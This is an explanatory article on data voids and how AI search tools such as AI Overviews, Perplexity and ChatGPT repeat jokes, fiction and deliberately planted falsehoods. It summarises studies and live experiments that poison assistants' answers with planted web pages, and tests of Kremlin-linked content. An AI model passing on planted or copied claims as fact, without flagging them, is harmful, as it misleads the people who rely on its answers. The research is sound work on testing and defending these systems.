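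Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, and Reid described some of them:

- better detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an AI Overview
- less satire and humour in the answers
- less user-generated content (forum posts, comments and social media posts published without editorial checks) where it could lead to misleading advice
- fewer AI Overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful
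- additional restrictions for health queries, alongside an existing aim to show no AI Overviews for hard news

Several of these would help with one famous answer but not the other. A filter for nonsensical queries might catch the question about rocks, but the question about cheese is a sensible one. A limit on user-generated content would apply to the Reddit comment but not to ResFrac's page, which a company published on its own site. The limit on satire covers the rocks answer only if the system can recognise satire, which is very hard when the satire has been copied onto an engineering company's website. Similarly, the health restrictions apply only if the system recognises that eating rocks is a health matter, even though the query contains no medical words.

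Google seemed to show fewer AI Overviews after the launch, but estimates of the drop vary widely. Roytburg reports that the marketing company BrightEdge estimated that the share of search results with an AI Overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed this, saying BrightEdge had used a narrow set of queries and included people who had opted out. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) reports a drop from 27% to 11%. In spring 2026, WashU's researchers found AI Overviews on 13.7% of searches, but on nearly 65% of those phrased as questions. They used trending topics, so the rate for rare questions may differ, but a fringe query typed as a full question has the form that most often produces an AI Overview.

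### Whether to answer at all

404 Media's *Behind the Blog* called Reid's post damage control that blamed users and the media for using Google in the wrong ways. Reid wrote that some of the new searches seemed aimed at producing errors, and some probably were. But this does not explain the glue answer, because people whose pizza toppings slide off have good reason to ask about it.

Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* describes Google's argument about rare queries as almost circular. Google advertised AI Overviews by showing how they handled long, unusual requests, such as a week of cheap microwave meals for a student in a dormitory. Hardly anyone has typed that exact request, and no single page answers it, but Google promoted the system's ability to assemble an answer anyway. When the system did the same for a question about eating rocks, Google said it had failed because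 the question was rare.

The web has thousands of microwave recipes that a system can combine into a new plan, so that request does not really fall into a void, whereas there are no sound recommendations about eating rocks. But this difference helps Google's defence only if the system can reliably tell the two situations apart, and in May 2024 it evidently could not. Pixel Envy also quotes Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, who objected to the reliance on top web results because, in his view, Google's ranking does not favour accurate pages over pages optimised to rank well.

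A system that finds only a joke can also decline to answer. Suzan Verberne, a professor at Leiden University who works on language processing, told MIT Technology Review that Google could add a step that flags risky queries and refuses to generate answers for them. She added that developers could train models to recognise unanswerable questions and instruct them to assess the quality of each document before writing. Users who asked the rocks question would have lost very little if the system had refused, since they would still have seen the ordinary search results. Google's filter for nonsensical queries partly follows this approach.

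The cheese question has good answers, so refusing to answer it would have been a poor response. The system needed to leave out the joke and keep the rest. Excluding forums is one crude way to do that, but Reid defended them as often "a great source of authentic, first-hand information". The pizza example supports her. People learn things from failed pizzas that a recipe may not mention, and the remark about too much sauce was also a Reddit comment. A ban on Reddit would have removed the correct diagnosis along with the joke. Bender also values forums, where people with the same illness can share what they have learned, but she notes that a reader might want to confirm such advice before acting on it. In an AI Overview, that reader may not realise that the advice came from a forum.

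Google limited user-generated content in AI Overviews but did not exclude it. WashU found in 2026 that AI Overviews relied on this content less than the first page of ordinary search results did.

### How news coverage fed the error

The glue answer returned within two weeks of Reid's post. Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got an AI Overview that again recommended adding some. 9to5Google reports that the sources this time were news articles about the original mistake, and Roytburg identifies one as from Business Insider. The Verge got the same result, but reporters at Android Authority, 9to5Google and Fortune could not produce an AI Overview, and 9to5Google concluded that Google had disabled it.

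Unlike the original query, McMillen's contained a false premise, because he asked how much glue to put on pizza as if glue belonged there. Before May 2024, probably almost nothing on the web matched that query except the Reddit joke. Then journalists published articles containing the words "glue" and "pizza" along with the quantity, so reputable pages matched it too.

News coverage can help in such cases, as it did with "crisis actors" in 2018. The glue articles also debunked the error, and anyone who opened one would have understood that Google had made a mistake. But a system that searches the same article for an amount of glue will find an eighth of a cup. If it copies the amount without the words attributing it to a faulty AI Overview, it turns an accurate report into bad advice. Ranking sources by credibility would not have prevented this, because the articles were credible.

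This can happen without a language model. Android Authority got no AI Overview for McMillen's query, but it got a featured snippet, which copies text without using generative AI. The snippet highlighted "an eighth of a cup" from a recent news article. The context disappeared because Google displayed a few words without the sentences around them.

Roytburg compares the episode with "Google bombing", a prank from the 2000s. In 2005 a search for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush's official biography, because pranksters on many websites had used those words as the text of links to it. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to stop this. Google bombing needed many people working towards the same result, whereas the journalists who wrote about glue were trying to discredit the advice but could hardly report the mistake without describing it.

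### Similar errors in 2025 and 2026

Google's changes did not end these errors. Ben Black, who runs the Welsh community news site Cwmbran Life, publishes a made-up story every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. On 1 April 2025 he searched for his old stories and found an AI Overview stating that the town reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts.

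Black had labelled the story as a prank on the afternoon he published it. According to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*, a larger national news site copied it the next day without his permission and never took it down, despite his efforts. A website about learning to drive also repeated the claim. The correction on Black's page did not change the copies, and The Onion's article on ResFrac's site was a similar case. "Reportedly" in the AI Overview was accurate, in that other sites had reported the claim, but readers could not tell from it that the story was a joke.

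In December 2025 the novelist Chuck Wendig, who has no cat, discovered that an AI Overview credited him with one called Boomba. This is an ordinary data void, since people without cats rarely publish a page saying so. Further searches gave him more imaginary pets and cited his own blog as the source, although PC Gamer found that the blog had never mentioned Boomba or the next cat, Franken. Wendig wrote a post mocking the answers and ended it with a cat he had invented, Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who wears a top hat and speaks limited Cantonese. Six weeks later an AI Overview was presenting Sir Mewlington as real and citing the post.

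Jon Goodey, who works in search engine optimisation, noticed that an AI tool he used for his newsletter had invented a Google "core update", a broad change to how Google ranks pages. In March 2026, he published an article about the update on LinkedIn anyway to see what would happen. By his account, in Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It's Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google*, the article reached the first page of results and an AI Overview repeated the update as fact. Other websites then published long articles about it, with invented technical details such as a "Gemini 4.0 Semantic Filter". Anyone who checked the claim after that would have found several sites that appeared to confirm it.

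Experienced researchers can get caught in such loops too. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) recalls finishing a story for the investigative newsroom ProPublica when an AI-driven feedback loop led him to believe he had missed something major. The loop centered on a fictional website that belonged to a real company.

The most extensive case involved the SCP Foundation, an openly fictional collaborative horror project whose contributors write about invented creatures and objects in the style of secret government files. In June 2026 Futurism found at least 20 AI Overviews that presented its entries as fact. One entry concerns SCP-426, a toaster that makes everyone refer to it in the first person. The AI Overview about it was written in the first person and described the toaster as "safely secured in a windowless containment chamber".

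ResFrac's page had no label that a system could have read. The SCP Foundation's website plainly describes its contents as invented (The Next Web, 2026), but the passages the model receives may not include that statement, or the model may not apply it to them.

The errors were hard to find afterwards. 24 Kanal's *AI Overviews потрапив у пастку фанатської фантастики*, a Ukrainian news report, describes how Pranob Mehrotra of Digital Trends tried to reproduce them. A search for SCP-565, a severed head that walks like a crab, no longer produced an AI Overview, and AI Mode, another of Google's AI search features, correctly called it a fictional anomaly. His searches for other entries did not reproduce the errors either. The second glue answer had disappeared just as quickly in 2024. Reid wrote that Google prefers changes that improve broad sets of queries to fixing them one by one, but outsiders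 cannot tell from a missing AI Overview which kind of fix Google made.

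## How a language model turns a few weak pages into a confident answer

A language model often receives only a plain-text extract of a web page, without the design, author's name or surrounding site that a person would see. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built a retrieval system that imitates common ones. It reduces each page to raw text, without the web address, date or headings. It then divides the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or word fragments), each starting 256 tokens after the last, and keeps only the window whose embedding best matches the question. The extracts averaged 365 words. A notice that the page is fiction can easily fall outside the extract.

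Other systems give the model more information. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested search agents that received a title, some content and a web address for each result. The address can help only if the model associates the site with something relevant, and it can mislead when a serious company hosts a joke, as ResFrac did.

Standard RAG also treats all retrieved documents as equally valid, whatever their origin or credibility, according to *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Developers can add credibility scores, but without them the model has to judge which extracts to trust from their wording, any names attached to them, and what it learned in training.

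### Familiar facts and unknown names

A page can contradict what the model learned in training, or it can make a claim about something the model has never encountered. Advice to eat rocks contradicts the training data, since any large model has trained on plenty of text about what people can digest. The supplement Ulvexa is unknown to the model because its inventor made up the name, so the training data neither supports nor contradicts the seller's pages.

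In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They tested six models on 3,629 questions about news events, each with a short passage that supported a false answer. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote most of these passages as fluent news reports. In the main prompt, the researchers warned the models that the passage might be incorrect and told them to give the answer they believed was right. About half the events happened before the models' training data ended, and the rest after. The table shows how often five of the models gave the false answer.

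| Model | Events before the training cutoff | Events after the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% |

The sixth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was asked only about the later events and gave the false answer to 71.6% of those questions, the lowest rate of the six.

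A model may not know about an event that happened before the cutoff, so Lai and Huang also asked every question without a passage. For the older events, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer in 33.1% of the cases where it had answered correctly on its own, and in 76.4% of the others. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 63.2% and 91.6%. Knowing the correct answer clearly made both models less likely to adopt the false one, but a single unsigned passage could still change their answers.

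This experiment is simpler than a real search because each model saw one passage, with no source and no competing page, but those conditions resemble a data void quite closely. The grading is a weakness. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and graded the answers, and no human checked the grades, although a second model agreed with 92% of them in a sample. The six models are also at least a year older than the newest ones. Newer models may more reliably give correct facts from their training when a passage contradicts them, but training on existing text can't cover a supplement that someone invents next week.

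Relying more on training also has a drawback, because facts change. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models reports that contradicted known facts. Some reports were false, and others were legitimate updates. When given three identical reports, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 31% of the false claims and 39% of the updates. When the reports were about invented people, about whom the models had no prior information, the models accepted false and true claims at almost the same rate.

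The developer's instructions also affect whether the model follows the passage or its training. One of Lai and Huang's prompts told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to use it as the primary basis for the answer. With this prompt, GPT-5.1's rate of false answers about the older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. Under the main prompt, o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra as Joe Biden's choice for health secretary in December 2020, but under the checking prompt it switched to Julian Castro, the name in the false passage. A false passage can pass such a check because it can be relevant, coherent and complete, and the prompt then directs the model to base its answer mainly on that passage.

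Another prompt warned of deliberately misleading passages and told the model to trust its own knowledge first. This restored more than 80% of the correct answers that each model had lost. But on a set of later events, it reduced o4-mini's rate of false answers only from 82.3% to 75.2%, presumably because the model had little knowledge of those events.

A reader would probably not notice any of this. Lai and Huang picked out 31 later-event questions, such as when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, that o4-mini had answered correctly on its own but got wrong under the checking prompt. They asked the model to state what it knew, compare that with the passage, and then answer. It gave the false answer in 27 cases, and its responses did not mention its earlier answer or point out a conflict. Some of the longer responses included arguments for the false claim.

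### What models found convincing in 2024

Wan and colleagues were among the first to use real web pages to study which page a model's answer follows when two disagree. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages that supported each side. They then gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and told it to use only the information in the text. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

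In every model except GPT-4, the win rate depended strongly on how closely a paragraph's embedding matched the question. Readability and range of vocabulary made no difference. When the researchers had a model edit the paragraphs, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective did not help, and some of these changes made a paragraph less successful than a control version that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. But a paragraph won considerably more often after they added an opening sentence saying that the text was about the question, even though this sentence contained no evidence.

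When the researchers asked the models to rate how convincing single paragraphs were, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models sided with in their answers.

If this still holds, a fringe page can benefit twice from repeating the wording of a question. The close match helps a conspiracy site rank high in the search, then helps it again when the model weighs it against a drier page from a hospital.

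The five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now very old, and the prompt prevented them from using their own knowledge. The study showed that the models ignored signs of reliability in the writing, but the extracts had no web addresses or dates, so it could not test how the models would respond to the name of a hospital or a newspaper.

### Whether newer models prefer credible sources

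Models released since then do respond to the name of a source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and training could not help because none of it was real. The researchers then attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media accounts, and measured

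preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 65% when A's table is attributed to a newspaper and B's to a social media account, the preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and governments ranked above newspapers overall. All 13 preferred a table with a source to one without.

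For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same content, attributed to different real publishers, and asked which was better. Larger models had stronger preferences, and telling models to disregard the source had little effect. Some preferences were sensible. The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of comparisons when the paper was about medicine and 19% when it was about computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its social media handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by using a familiar-looking name.

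Song and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in real web searches for products, hotels and research papers. Among items that met the same requirements, every model favoured some sites and avoided others. The researchers also looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, and the model picked only one, it typically picked the worse one 68% of the time. When the better item came from the favoured site, it picked the worse one 2% of the time. Hiding the sites' names and addresses weakened the preferences.

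Choosing a hotel differs from judging a factual claim, and a preference for Booking.com over Expedia has nothing to do with accuracy, but one of the study's findings does apply to thin evidence. When a product listing left out the price, some agents justified choosing a favoured shop by saying it was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference in all five models that the researchers tested this way. A model may therefore rely on a site's reputation most when the page itself contains little information.

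These results are more encouraging than those from 2024, but a model's preference for newspapers over anonymous accounts helps least in a data void. When two pages disagree, the preference can determine which one the model follows. It can't help if there is only one page, or if every page comes from the same sort of unknown website.

Repetition can also cancel the preference. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from social media, and all 13 models switched to the social media version. The average shift was 30 points when both tables came from the same account and 34 when they came from different accounts. But when a single table listed both accounts as its sources, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still preferred the government table. Repeating the text evidently mattered much more than the number of sources. Telling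 the models not to be influenced by repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Together with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect by nearly four fifths in Gemma 3 4B, the one small model they tried it on.

### False corroboration

Several pages that make the same claim are good evidence only if their writers found it out separately. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

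likelihood ratio = P(page appears if the claim is true) ÷ P(page appears if the claim is false)

Suppose a page is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. One such page triples the odds that the claim is true, and four independent ones multiply them by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. But if three of the four pages are copies of the first, the four together only triple the odds, because the copies would have been made whether or not the claim was true. A claim that starts at 10% therefore rises to 90% with four independent pages, but only to 25% with one page and three copies.

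| Pages found | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Four copies of one page | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Two independent pages, each copied once | 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Four independent pages | 81 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Anyone who mistakes the four copies for independent sources will be 90% sure of the claim when they should be only 25% sure. Some copies do add a little evidence. If an editor makes a phone call before reprinting a story, that copy might multiply the odds by 1.2 instead of 1. In a data void, even the first page may multiply the odds by less than 3. A seller who invents a supplement will praise it whether or not it works, so the seller's pages have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and even a hundred of them barely change the odds.

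Metales and colleagues tested whether models make this mistake. They asked four models whether false claims about invented people were true, giving them no report, one report, or several reports from different invented outlets. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows how many they accepted with reports, based on 80 claims for each figure.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical reports with a note that they share one source |
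|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

A model that reasoned as in the calculation would accept a claim backed by three identical reports about as often as a claim backed by one. The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted claims with three reports far more often, and the note about the shared source made no significant difference. Both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so acceptance did not simply rise with the number of copies. Copies could have little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash because it accepted almost any claim backed by a single report.

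Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a statistically insignificant rise in acceptance from 64% to 76%. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, although different wording does not mean that anyone checked the facts separately. When the note appeared, its acceptance fell to zero, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. Acceptance should have been near 64%, because three copies of a report provide no more evidence than one. The model seems to have taken the note as a warning about the claim.

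When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of the false claims after reading one report, 41% after three copies, and none after three reworded reports.

Copies are common even in ordinary journalism. Metales and colleagues sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-identical version at another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication, and readers can usually find out that such copies share a source.

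The obvious remedy is to remove copies before the model sees them. In a simulated stream of news, showing the models one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims by at most about 4 points. Software that compares wording can detect reprints, but it failed to link any of the articles that three language models had rewritten to the originals. A second method checked whether the later article added names, dates or figures, which rewrites rarely do. It caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them. It caught only 17% of cases where two outlets had worked from the same source, because journalists tend to add details.

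### The "Perspectives" update

In 2025 Lily Ray, a search consultant who publishes as lilyraynyc, asked Perplexity for the latest news on search engine optimisation. Its answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that emphasised deeper expertise. Ray knew at once that this was wrong, because Google had not named its core updates for years, it already used the name "Perspectives" for a search feature, and she would have received many messages after a real update. Perplexity cited two posts on the blogs of search marketing agencies that she judged to be AI-written. ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews later described the nonexistent update too.

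Other websites gave plenty of details about the update. Publisher Collective's *Google’s September 2025 Update* presented it as a big shift in how Google evaluates content. *Google's September 2025 Algorithm Update Destroyed Traditional SEO Overnight* (2025) described marketing teams waking up on 13 September to find their strategies obsolete. In mid-October, LeadAdvisors' *Google September Core Update* (2025) gave the update's code name as "Perspective" and listed a new tiebreaker that favoured first-hand experience.

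Real changes that month probably made the story more believable. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reported on 22 September that Google had finished a 27-day update against spam. It also covered the effects of Google's decision to block "num", a setting in search addresses that requested more results per page. LeadAdvisors listed the removal of this setting as part of the imaginary update, so a reader who checked that detail would have found it was true. Many site owners were presumably trying to explain what they saw in their statistics, and a search for the update by name led to pages that assumed it was real.

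Ray's working theory is that one AI-written article invents a detail, automated sites copy and reword it, and others copy them, until the claim has enough citations for an assistant to treat it as fact. She did not trace which page came first, so the theory is unproven in this case, but it fits the way the pages agree on the update's name and differ in the details. By the calculation above, the two posts that Perplexity cited would multiply the odds that the update was real by 9 if they were independent and by 3 if one copied the other. They would not change the odds if a program had made up the update regardless of what Google was doing.

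Repetition across sites may not have been necessary. In January 2026, Ray published an AI-generated article on her own site about another core update that had never happened, and added that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews were repeating the claim, although hers was the only site making it. When asked about the pizza, the AI Overview connected that detail to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. Ray wondered whether her site's standing in the search industry had helped. ChatGPT repeated the claim too, but noted that the announcement did not match Google's official communications.

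ChatGPT's remark was based on the absence of a page that ought to exist, which is evidence an assistant can easily overlook. Suppose Google announces 99 of every 100 core updates. The chance of finding no announcement is then 1% if an update is real and 100% if it is imaginary. The missing announcement therefore divides the odds that the update is real by 100, which more than offsets the factor of 81 from even four independent pages. But a search returns only pages that exist, so nothing in the assistant's extracts represents this evidence unless the assistant specifically looks for Google's announcement and notices that there isn't one.

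Another false version of the story has since appeared on the website of Something Inc. It merges Ray's two experiences and claims that she invented the September update and spread it through AI-generated blog posts as an experiment. Ray says she came across the update in an answer from Perplexity. An assistant that searches for the origin of the "Perspectives" update can now find both explanations.

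## How often thin sourcing leads to a false answer

Ray got an imaginary core update into AI Overviews with one article on her own website, but one success is a poor guide to how often such pages succeed. A useful estimate requires testing many false pages, asking questions about each, and counting failures as well as successes. Guerra and colleagues ran such an experiment on the live web and published it in October 2026. They found much lower rates of false answers than Lai and Huang, in whose tests models gave the false answer to most questions about recent events. This is partly because Lai and Huang gave the model the false passage, whereas an assistant on the web has to find the page first.

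### Fifty-six planted pages

Two of the researchers drafted 90 short false claims that covered the five kinds of data void and five subject areas: business, health, law, politics and technology. The team kept 56, rejecting claims because, for example, good pages on the subject already existed or the claim might harm a stranger who came across it. The remaining claims were harmless and often silly. One was that small aircraft are always red, a finding tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow and credited to a fictional Professor Benji Nato. The researchers published one web page for each claim. Invented details such as the professor's name let them recognise a page's content in an answer that didn't link to it.

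Before publishing anything, the researchers put 23 of the questions to ChatGPT. It denied the claim in 17 cases. In the other six, it connected the question to a real concept, and three of those answers included statements with no source. ChatGPT therefore handled the lack of sources reasonably well, although it made some unsupported claims even when nobody had planted anything.

Twenty-five days after the pages went up, the researchers asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of the 56 claims in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 responses, or 31%. The assistants cited it in 144 responses, used it without a link in five, and only listed the link in seven.

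The outcome depended most on which site hosted the page. Guerra and colleagues put 20 pages on a website more than six years old (high visibility), 21 on new sites that Google had indexed (medium), and 15 on new sites that search engines had to find on their own (low). The table shows how often the page appeared in any form.

| Assistant | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility | All pages |
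|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 47 of 60 (78%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 0 of 45 | 56 of 168 (33%) |
| ChatGPT | 23 of 60 (38%) | 27 of 63 (43%) | 0 of 45 | 50 of 168 (30%) |
| Sonar Pro | 31 of 60 (52%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 0 of 45 | 50 of 168 (30%) |

Low-visibility pages never appeared, presumably because the search systems had not found them. Excluding those pages raises the overall rate to 42.3%. Differences in how the team wrote the pages had no detectable effect.

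The three assistants have similar figures in the last column, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. The assistants differ much more in the other columns. Gemini included most of the pages on the established site and few of those on new sites, while ChatGPT included both at similar rates. The researchers did not test for this pattern in their statistical model, and it may not hold in a larger sample. If it does, switching assistants would help someone avoid some bad pages but expose them to others.

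### Which voids were easiest to fill

The planted page appeared in 49% of responses about breaking news but only 19% of responses to problematic queries, which in this experiment were loaded questions built on a conspiracy theory. The rates for the other three kinds of void were between 27% and 33%.

Some kinds of void had more high-visibility pages than others, so Guerra and colleagues also fitted a model that adjusts for this. The model gives each kind an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds that the page appears, compared with the average of all five kinds. The ratio was 3.57 for breaking news and 0.29 for problematic (conspiracy-style) queries. If a page had a one-in-three chance of appearing in an average void, its chance would be about 64% in a breaking-news void and 13% in a problematic-query void. The breaking-news estimate is rough, since the data are compatible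 with any ratio from about 1.6 to 8.2.

The researchers suggest that breaking-news pages benefit from being recent and linked to a real event, and that loaded questions may trigger safeguards, but they could not test either explanation. The individual results fit the second explanation. Of the 19 responses in which a conspiracy-style page appeared, 15 concerned three claims about business practices, such as that investors screen founders by their DNA. The page claiming that governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas appeared in none of the nine responses on that topic, even though it was on the established site. But the web already has many pages that debunk other 5G theories, so there may have been more related material for the assistants to find on that claim than on the one about founders' DNA.

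The breaking-news result probably applies better to small rumours than to major events. For ethical reasons, the researchers attached nearly all these claims to trade fairs, summits and funding announcements. One page presented the green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi as coordinated political branding, and it appeared in all nine responses. Journalists had no reason to write about the jackets, whereas newspapers publish accurate reports within hours of a mass shooting. The researchers did attach one nonsensical claim, about a company that made acrylic nails, to the heavily covered Epstein files. It appeared in only one of nine responses, possibly because the news coverage crowded it out, but one page is too little evidence to tell.

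Much of the variation had no obvious cause. Eight of the 41 pages with medium or high visibility never appeared. After adjusting for everything they measured, Guerra and colleagues attributed nearly 37% of the remaining variation to unexplained differences between individual voids.

### Flags and skeptical questions

Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page's content, 40 (26.8%) included a warning, such as a remark that the claim was unverified or that mainstream outlets did not confirm it. The other 109, about 22% of all 504 responses, passed the content on without a warning. Among questions about pages with medium or high visibility, that share was about 30%.

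Skeptical users did a little better, as the table shows. Its last column combines the two earlier ones into the share of all responses that contained unflagged planted content.

| Tone of question | Page appeared | Flagged, where the response cited or used the content | Content passed on without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 57 of 168 (34%) | 14 of 55 (25%) | 41 of 168 (24%) |
| Neutral | 52 of 168 (31%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 42 of 168 (25%) |
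| Skeptical | 47 of 168 (28%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |

Tone made no significant difference to whether the planted page appeared, but skeptical phrasing such as "I have some doubts about" made a flag more likely. Even so, when answers to skeptical questions used a planted page, more than half did not flag it. Guerra and colleagues describe the benefit as weak. The fall from 25% to 15% in the last column looks more worthwhile, but they did not test that combined figure for significance. Gemini flagged least often. For neutral questions, it included the planted content 18 times and flagged it once.

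The planted page appeared in 31% of responses to the neutral question. This rose to 39% when the researchers added phrases from the page to the question, and to 34% when they instead asked the assistant to prioritise newer discussions.

The 109 unflagged responses were not all equally wrong. For the voids based on a fragmented concept, the team gave a familiar idea an unfamiliar name, such as "dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication. An assistant that cited such a page could have explained two-factor authentication correctly. The researchers also invented the name "Mandate Skew Index" for the gap between a party's share of the vote and its power in government. An assistant that repeats this definition correctly gives the term's only meaning, but it misleads the reader if it implies that political scientists use the term. The claim about founders' DNA is more plainly false,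 and a reader might act on it.

The 22% figure may also understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Only one page supported each claim, and Metales and colleagues found that some models accept false claims much more readily when several reports repeat them.

### Questions about Kremlin propaganda

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much lower rate for claims that already existed online. On 22 April 2025 the researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk. Of the 13 prompts, three concerned famous claims, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, five came from an earlier NewsGuard report, and five asked about details that appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources. The researchers ran every prompt on each chatbot four times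 in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 responses.

The chatbot supported the false claim in 21 responses (5%) and cited a Pravda site in 34 (8%), though one appendix lists 32 such citing responses. Only four responses did both.

All the Pravda citations came from niche prompts. When the researchers asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, Copilot cited a Pravda site all eight times. When they asked about the better-known claim that this was happening in Ukraine, which news organisations had debunked many times, no chatbot cited one. Obscurity alone was not enough, though, since five of the ten niche prompts never produced a Pravda citation.

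The effective sample is also smaller than 416 responses, because repeated runs usually gave the same result. The 34 citations come from five of the 52 possible pairings of a chatbot with a prompt, four with Copilot and one with Grok-2.

The researchers wanted to test the theory of "LLM grooming", which holds that Kremlin-linked publishers flood the web with false claims to get them into chatbots' training data or search results. They argue that successful grooming would have led to Pravda citations on all sorts of prompts, and that citations on niche prompts alone point to data voids. Data voids explain the citations well, but the false answers less well. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited a Pravda site. A model could give a false answer without citing any source if it had learned the claim in training or made it up. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out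 made-up answers, but they consider data voids more likely because several chatbots supported the same claims.

In 30 responses, the chatbot cited a Pravda site but did not endorse the claim. Ten of these called the claim unverified, nine connected it with disinformation campaigns or outlets that spread disinformation, and only one said that the cited Pravda site was itself such an outlet. The other ten described "conflicting reports", which presents the claim as an open question on which a propaganda site and a newspaper disagree.

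### NewsGuard's 33%

In March 2025, a month before that test, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions, a far more alarming figure. The report made the idea of LLM grooming widely known.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes NewsGuard's report for not including the full set of prompts or the rules for classifying answers, for relying on obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting as failures some answers in which the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation. The last criticism is the most damaging because, if it is correct, NewsGuard's figure overstates how often chatbots misled people. Without the classification rules, nobody outside the company can work out by how much.

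The choice of obscure prompts is easier to defend. They make the result a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see, but they are necessary for testing how chatbots behave in a data void. Ten of the 13 prompts in the later test were also niche, including the five from NewsGuard. On those five, the chatbots cited a Pravda site in 14 of 160 responses, or 9%. The published results do not show how many of the 160 responses supported the false claim, so we cannot use them to check the 33% figure directly.

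The two tests were only weeks apart, so improvements to the chatbots are unlikely to explain much of the difference. However, the companies could have corrected the specific answers that NewsGuard publicised, which would have lowered the later rate on the borrowed prompts.

### A hot dog champion and an invented disease

Two other tests with invented facts drew more public attention, although neither produced a rate. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and posted it on his personal website. Newser's *It Was Frighteningly Easy to Make AI Believe a Hot Dog Lie* (2026) describes how he ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that he had made up. Some of his rivals were also invented, and the others were real journalists who had given him permission. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly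 easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the article's claims as fact within 24 hours, while Anthropic's Claude reportedly was not fooled.

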